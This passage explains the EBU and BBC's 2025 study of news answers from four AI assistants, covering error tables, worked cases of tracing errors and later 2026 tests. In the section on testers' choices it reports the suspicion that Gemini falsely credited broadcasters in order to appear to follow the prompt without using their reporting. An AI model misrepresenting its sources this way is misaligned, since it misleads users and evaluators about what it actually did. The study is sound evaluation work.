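The BBC then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 organisations in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of the same four assistants, in 14 languages. They collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and 271 journalists rated 2,709 of them on five criteria:

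- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotations
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources support the claims
- separation of opinion from fact
- editorialising, meaning opinions that the assistant added to the broadcaster's own reporting
- context, meaning whether a reader without special knowledge would get a complete and fair answer

For each criterion, journalists could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". A significant accuracy issue was one that could materially mislead the reader. The table gives the percentage of answers with significant issues. The accuracy column leaves out quotations, which the journalists rated separately.

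| Assistant | Any criterion | Sourcing | Accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 14 | 13 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 18 | 23 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 16 | 10 |
| All four | 45 | 31 | 17 | 14 |

With quotations included, the overall rate of significant accuracy problems rises to 20 per cent. The better-known figure of 45 per cent covers all five criteria, so it is not the share of answers that contained false news. An answer with no links to specific articles counted as having a significant sourcing problem even if it was entirely accurate, and 42 per cent of Gemini's answers had no such links. Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the lowest rate of inaccuracy outside quotations. Its quotations were the least reliable, with significant problems in 20 per cent of the answers that included quotations.

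Results also varied with the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combined articles from different dates when a story was developing. Several answers on Myanmar mentioned an early American estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. This was a forecast with a 35 per cent probability, but Perplexity presented it as a figure awaiting official confirmation.

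### Which step failed?

An assistant can give a wrong answer because its search missed the right page, because the page it found was out of date, or because it summarised a good page badly. The ratings do not separate these causes, but some of the published examples contain enough information to identify the cause.

In December 2024 the BBC asked Copilot for the latest on the Scottish independence debate. It replied, "Recently, First Minister Nicola Sturgeon launched a fresh campaign for a referendum". Sturgeon was no longer in office. Someone tracing the error could proceed as follows:

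1. Compare the answer with the cited page. Copilot's only source was a BBC live page from 2022, which did describe Sturgeon launching a campaign. Apart from the word "recently", the summary was faithful.
2. Check whether the page was still current. It was not, so the outdated page explains the false statement.
3. Look for a newer page that the assistant could have used. The BBC had published more recent coverage and had lifted its usual block on the assistants, so the search step probably chose badly.
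4. Give the same model only the newer coverage and repeat the question. A correct answer would confirm that the search was at fault, while another mention of Sturgeon as first minister would point to the model.

The BBC did not carry out the last step, but the first three are good evidence that the search was at fault. Most of this answer would have passed a metric that compares a summary with its sources.

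In another case, Copilot found the right article about Gisèle Pelicot, the French rape survivor, but summarised it wrongly. It stated that blackouts and memory loss led her to discover the crimes against her. According to the BBC article it cited, she learned of them from the police, who showed her videos they had found.

Chatbots can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. In May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot cited a Wikipedia article about Francis and gave the date of his death in the next sentence, so it had the information to avoid the mistake. One of ChatGPT's two links led to Wikipedia's article about Yle, which suggests that its search had failed and the model was relying on its training data. Gemini cited no sources, so its answer could not be traced.

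Even a full set of links may not include every page the model used. In an answer about shoplifting, Copilot described plain-clothes police operations that appeared in none of the BBC articles it cited. Some of the details seem to have come from a police website that it did not cite. A reader who checked only the links would conclude that the model had invented these details. The companies could check their records of the pages retrieved, but outsiders can only infer the source.

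The EBU and BBC's tables give a rough indication of how often errors come from the summarising step. When journalists found a significant inaccuracy in an assistant's answer, they also recorded whether the assistant had inaccurately reproduced content it cited from their own outlet. They said it had in 288 of 464 answers (62 per cent). This suggests that bad summarising is common, but the instructions elsewhere describe the question more loosely, as whether the problem occurred where the assistant cited the outlet. Some journalists may therefore have said yes when the assistant had correctly summarised an outdated page.

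### The testers' choices

The broadcasters based the questions on real searches by their audiences and did not try to trick the assistants. However, they began each prompt by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which may have caused some of the errors. Gemini made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources in 54 per cent of its answers, typically with phrases such as "according to CBC News", while no other assistant did so in more than 4 per cent. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini was citing the broadcasters to appear to follow the request without actually using their reporting. People who ask a question without this request might see fewer such claims.

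Many of the broadcasters also normally block the assistants from their websites but removed the blocks for the test. The assistants could therefore read articles they usually cannot access, so their everyday answers on the same topics may be worse.

Journalists are well qualified to judge how an assistant has used their own outlet's work, and in the first BBC study many had written the cited articles. They also have reasons to be strict. The broadcasters want tighter regulation of AI companies, and the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada is among the media organisations suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Hiding the assistants' names prevented the journalists from favouring particular products, but they could still have judged all of them harshly. However, project teams checked that there was clear evidence for every significant problem.

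The share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26 to 67 per cent across the sets of ratings, and the share with significant accuracy problems from 8 to 40 per cent. Each set had only about 120 answers, but chance alone would not produce so wide a range. Each broadcaster's journalists rated only the answers generated for that broadcaster, so the assistants may have done worse in some languages, or some journalists may have rated more harshly. The study was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

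Neither report includes a reply from the four companies.

### Changes since 2025

In the six months between the BBC's two tests, the share of its answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 per cent, which is more than chance would readily explain. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 per cent, but that drop is within the margin of error, which is about 7 points with 323 answers in the first test and 237 in the second. The tests also differed in ways that could affect the results. The first used paid versions of at least three assistants, while the second used free ones, which should have made improvement harder. On the other hand, the broadcasters had to settle the second set of questions further ahead, so it probably contained fewer fast-moving stories.

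ChatGPT's default model had changed from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5 by the time the larger study appeared in October 2025. The EBU (2025) hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis, but nobody appears to have published a repeat. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures in July 2026. It also reports that 10 per cent of people surveyed used chatbots for news, up from 7 per cent in the EBU and BBC's report.

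Other tests from 2026 asked different questions and had mixed results. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the falsehood (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). But the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims circulating online, in some cases after the charity had published its corrections.

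Neither test shows whether the 2025 error rates have fallen, because rejecting a false premise is a different task from combining several accurate reports. The NPR test did cover one product that the EBU and BBC had left out, the AI summaries above search results. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, found that these summaries did worse than the chatbots. The EBU and BBC had considered testing Google's version in 2025, but it often produced no summary for questions about current news.
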